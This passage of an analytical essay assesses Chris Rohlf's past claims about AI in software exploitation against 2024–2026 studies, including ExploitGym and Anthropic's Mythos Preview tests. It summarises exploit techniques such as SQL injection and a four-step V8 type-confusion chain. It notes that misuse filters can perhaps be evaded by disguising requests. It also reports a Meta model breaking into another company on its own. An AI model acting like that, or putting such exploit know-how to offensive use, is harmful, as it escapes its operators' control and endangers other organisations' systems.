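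Attackers may also be exploiting flaws faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reported a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and its first known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. The number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, so the drop probably comes from flaws that attackers used to take several months to exploit. The figures do not show whether AI contributed.

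Eighty days is plenty of time for Firefox, but many organisations are slower. A third of the known exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run many websites, often for small organisations with no security staff. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, a vendor's summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report, reports that older flaws make up nearly half of those that attackers persistently exploit. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now recommends patching a flaw within three days if attackers are already using it and it is either exposed to the public or could do serious damage.

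Sometimes even three days is too long. In 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, released fixes for two serious flaws. The programmer Simon Willison noted that exploits had been circulating since the night before because somebody had leaked the details.

Rohlf's worry about new points of attack also has some support. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products during the half-year. In one case, attackers combined two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, then stole login credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. These were only about 6% of the total, so AI products are still a small target.

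### The transition

Some people who share Rohlf's long-term optimism expect a few bad years first. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that the advantage would go to "the defense eventually, probably". They expected phones, browsers and large internet services to do well, because their makers can check and deliver fixes quickly. They foresaw perhaps a few years of constant hacks for cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking systems, which are harder to update. They advised owners to put these systems behind strict, regularly updated firewalls.

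Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, makes a stronger claim in *The End-State Fallacy* (2026). He accepts that AI may one day check every line of code and patch flaws before attackers can use them, but argues that for now it is increasing attackers' abilities faster than defenders' capacity to respond. VulnCheck's data do not show a surge in attacks by mid-2026, though the backlog of unfixed flaws is the sort of gap he has in mind. Rohlf could accept all of this and keep the forecast in his 2024 essay, which covers "the coming decades".

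One less hopeful reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay commented that attackers always win if AI finds only a random 1% of flaws. To see how far this is true, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an AI that finds a random share of them. The defenders go first and fix everything they find. The table gives the number of unfixed flaws that the attackers then find.

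| Share of flaws each side finds | If users install every fix | If users install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 |

If everyone installs the fixes, better AI helps attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If users install only half the fixes, better AI keeps helping attackers. Real flaws are not random, so two sides using the same model would find many of the same ones, which favours whoever looks first. But an attacker may need only one working flaw, and some devices never receive a fix.

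CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that neither attackers nor defenders have a predetermined advantage, and that decisions about AI research and deployment can shift the balance. Its first priority is stronger policies to improve cybersecurity in general, which would include getting people to install updates. It also recommends investing in AI that helps defenders more than attackers.

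## Judging what AI can do in hacking

In 2024 Rohlf reviewed two papers in which computer scientists at the University of Illinois tested whether AI could attack software by itself. He thought both papers claimed more than their experiments showed. AI models have improved so much since then that the papers are now mostly of historical interest, but later results help show how good his judgement was.

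### Fifteen flaws on test websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues built isolated websites containing 15 vulnerabilities and told AI agents to hack them. The researchers gave each agent a web browser, a terminal, a tool for running Python code and six documents about web hacking, but did not tell it which flaw to look for.

Several of the flaws allowed SQL injection. Many websites build database commands that include whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change what the database does. For example, adding a condition that is always true can make the database return every user's record.

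The agent had five tries of up to ten minutes at each flaw, and the researchers counted the flaw as hacked if at least one try worked. GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) this way, and 42.7% of its individual tries worked. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, hacked one flaw, and eight models that anyone could download hacked none.

The researchers also tried the GPT-4 agent on about 50 live websites that looked old and neglected. It found one cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker put a script into a page that other people open. The site held no personal information, and the researchers found no concrete harm from the flaw. They still described their results as "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models".

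Rohlf's main objection was that the researchers had not compared the agent with existing tools. Programs such as sqlmap and Burp already found and exploited these kinds of flaws by sending a site many variations of an attack. This works well on websites because a server usually returns an error message after a bad request and keeps running, whereas a failed memory exploit may crash its target. Without running those programs on the same sites, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new.

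He was right about that. The researchers estimated that hacking a site cost about $10 with GPT-4 and $80 with a human analyst, but they left out the scanners, which would probably have been cheaper than either. Rohlf went further and wrote that existing tools did as well or better for much less money. He hadn't tested that, and he couldn't have tested it on the same sites because the researchers hadn't published them.

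Some of his other complaints were weaker. He called the success rates low for a model that had probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but an attacker pays only to use it. Three of the 11 successes did come in only one of five tries, but that matters little on a website, where an attacker can cheaply try again. He also wrote that the flaw on the live site was not exploitable, although the researchers had reported only that they found no harm from it.

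The researchers withheld their prompt, the six documents and other details that might help criminals, and offered them to other researchers on request. Rohlf replied that the attacks were old and well known, so secrecy mostly prevented security experts from checking the work. In one example, GPT-4 read source code containing "_GET", a name that PHP websites use in server code. Visitors can't normally see that code, so Rohlf suspected that the agent had information a real attacker would lack.

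### Known flaws in real software

Two months later, the same group turned to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws not yet fixed on every system. They set up copies of the flawed software and gave the agent a public description of each flaw, usually from its CVE entry.

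GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five tries, and one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models and two existing tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Testing those tools brought the study closer to the comparison Rohlf had wanted, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

The agent could also search the web. Rohlf found that the US National Vulnerability Database linked to public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long. For a flaw in a ticketing system, an attacker apparently just had to visit a particular address and copy the secret key it returned. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably finding and assembling other people's exploits.

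He also gave GPT-4 the official description of one flaw and nothing else. It failed because the description lacked a necessary detail that the public exploits included.

His explanation fits another of the group's results. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified five of the 15 flaws, but it exploited only one of them. If it had been good at writing exploits, it should have done better once it knew what the flaw was. On the other hand, GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws with the descriptions, so at least two of those must have had no public exploit, unless Rohlf overlooked some. His own test was also limited, since he seems to have given GPT-4 no way to try things out, while the researchers' agent had a terminal and could learn from its mistakes.

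The researchers could have tested his explanation by giving the agent the descriptions but no web search. Publishing the agent's logs would also have helped. OpenAI had asked them not to release their prompts, which explains only part of the secrecy.

So the experiment did not prove that GPT-4 could write exploits independently, and Rohlf mostly claimed no more than that in the body of his review. But in the titles of both reviews, he wrote that agents "cannot" do these things, which he had not shown. He even gave reasons to think a better agent would have scored higher. He expected improved browser software to overcome one of the agent's two failures, and he found that GPT-4 could explain the Chinese text that the researchers blamed for the other.

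Who wrote the exploit also matters less to a victim than to a reviewer. The researchers put the cost of a successful attack at $8.80. At that price, an agent that only finds and runs published exploits would still be useful to a criminal attacking companies that haven't installed the fixes. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 could work as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", but he didn't consider this a new ability.

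Fang's group next studied zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. In an abstract that Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the group acknowledged that earlier agents performed poorly on real flaws that nobody had described to them. It responded by using a team of agents, with a planner, a manager and specialists in particular attacks. According to a revised version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of AI attacks on Linux, the success rate fell to roughly a quarter without the specialists, and Fang's group again kept its background documents secret. It is unclear whether the group answered Rohlf directly.

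### Rohlf's position in August 2025

Rohlf had changed his mind about some of this by August 2025, when CSET published his article *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*. It covers discovering, patching and exploiting flaws, in that order.

Rohlf was hopeful about using AI to find vulnerabilities. He pointed out that most new vulnerabilities are variants of old ones, so recognising patterns is a large part of the job, although people often criticise language models for only repeating patterns from their training data. He described agents that study a software library, write and run a fuzzer for it, interpret the crashes and propose fixes. But he thought the agents' tools still limited them. For instance, a fuzzer is unlikely to detect that an online shop has marked an order as paid when its payment provider has not.

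He also cited proofs that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program can reach an unsafe state. The proofs rule out a perfect flaw-finder, but they don't establish how many flaws a model can find in a particular browser.

Patching seemed harder to automate to Rohlf. A good fix has to block every route to the flaw without breaking or slowing the program. A model might instead "patch the exploit", stopping one attack but leaving the flaw in place. He suggested having models attack their own fixes, but warned that a failed attack doesn't prove a fix is complete.

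He abandoned much of what he had claimed about exploitation in his 2024 titles. He now wrote that leading models could generate exploits for simple web flaws, often with only minor changes by a person. But he wrote that they could not produce complex exploits, especially those for memory safety flaws in C and C++, in a "zero-shot manner". He seems to have meant in one attempt, without first running the target program. Source code alone does not reveal where ASLR will place a program in memory. He expected models to help experts by identifying reusable parts and building tests for their exploits.

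### Complete exploits in 2026

Less than six months later, agents were writing whole exploits. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which Heelan published in January 2026, describes a test of agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Heelan gave them a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, and added modern exploit mitigations and restrictions such as a ban on fixed memory positions. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six.

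Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, was a bigger step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits worked in a test program for the engine, not in a complete browser. In other work, however, the model combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

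Anthropic later tested Mythos Preview on one-day flaws too, using 18 recent Firefox security patches. The model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. A real attacker would still need to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues published a much larger test, *ExploitGym*, in May 2026. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and in the kernel, or core, of Linux. For each vulnerability, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had to write an exploit that ran unauthorised code and retrieved a secret.

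In the main test, agents had one attempt of up to two hours. Exploit mitigations and the AI companies' filters against misuse were off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the mitigations on. The table shows how many working exploits the two best models produced.

| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
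|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview exploited about 17% of the flaws without mitigations and 5% with them. Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* had argued in April 2026 that agents make laborious mitigations useless. That goes too far, since the mitigations stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's. But 45 exploits is a lot against such widely used defences.

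The totals probably understate what the models could do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks after the first two. The agents also often reached the secret through a different flaw from the one in the task. The table excludes these cases, which numbered 69 for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5.

A task solved by GPT-5.4, a weaker model that managed 54, shows what the work involved. It started with five lines of JavaScript that exposed a type confusion in one of V8's just-in-time compilers. On the normal version of V8, the five lines caused only a harmless error. The agent went on roughly as follows:

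1. It changed the input so that the compiler treated an ordinary object as text and read memory beyond it.
2. It used the addresses it found there to build a fake text object, which let it read any memory it chose.
3. It located the system's standard functions in memory.
4. It built more fake objects that tricked V8 into calling one of those functions, which retrieved the secret.

Rohlf's 2010 demonstration of the WebKit type confusion stopped at reading memory, while GPT-5.4 used the ability to read memory to run code. GPT-5.4's target was easier in one respect, because the mitigations were off. When the researchers turned them on, ASLR and V8's sandboxes blocked the exploit.

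Given these results, much of what Rohlf wrote about what models can do no longer holds. In April 2024 he saw little evidence that they could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a fair view then, but it is plainly out of date. He also denied that the leading models of the time were dangerous for cybersecurity, and nobody could reasonably claim the same about Mythos Preview.

His doubts about controls also look weaker. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any of the tasks. The researchers used their standard prompt, so a determined attacker might have done better by disguising the request.

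The 2025 claim about complex exploits is harder to judge. *ExploitGym* allowed one attempt per task, but in Mythos Preview's successful attempts, the agent called the model about 226 times on average and could run the program and revise its exploit as it went. Rohlf had written that a model might need to work this way, so his claim may still be literally true. He was wrong about the role models would play, though. He expected them to assist human exploit writers, but by spring 2026 they could often write working exploits without human help.

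In *AI Replication* (2024), Rohlf also judged the likelihood of AI autonomously copying itself "extremely low" in the short to medium term. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that a model at Rohlf's employer had gone online and broken into another company on its own, which is a serious failure of control but not replication.

### Better tests and remaining gaps

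Rohlf's criticisms of method have held up better than his estimates of what models could do. He worried that GPT-4 was looking up its answers. Carlini and colleagues kept Mythos Preview off the internet while it searched for flaws, and focused on zero-days because the answers could not have been in its training data. *ExploitGym* used AI judges to check whether each exploit used the intended flaw.

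Comparisons with other methods are still scarce. In 2024, Rohlf warned against confusing what AI can do with what only AI can do. *ExploitGym* ranks models against one another but doesn't test human experts or older automated tools on the same tasks, so it can't show how much a skilled attacker would gain. For finding flaws, years of earlier testing provide a rough comparison. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

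Secrecy is still a problem, though there is now a better reason for it. Fang and colleagues withheld details of attacks on test sites and publicly known flaws. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Instead, they published hashes, short codes that are each calculated from a document. Once a document is public, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that Anthropic had it in April.

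Anthropic hired security contractors to judge how serious the flaws were, because a hash can't show that. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Heelan could be more open and released the code for the QuickJS experiments so others could repeat them.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. *ExploitGym* is more independent, since university researchers designed it, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For most models, an exploit counted as a success only if two AI judges accepted it, one based on an OpenAI model and one on a Claude model. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues compared that judge with human experts on 58 exploits, it made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour. At that rate, perhaps five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes were wrongly accepted, too few to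 change the result.

Rohlf has made no known public comment on Mythos Preview or *ExploitGym*. The newest post in a January 2026 copy of his blog index is a short piece on AI agents from 22 November 2025.
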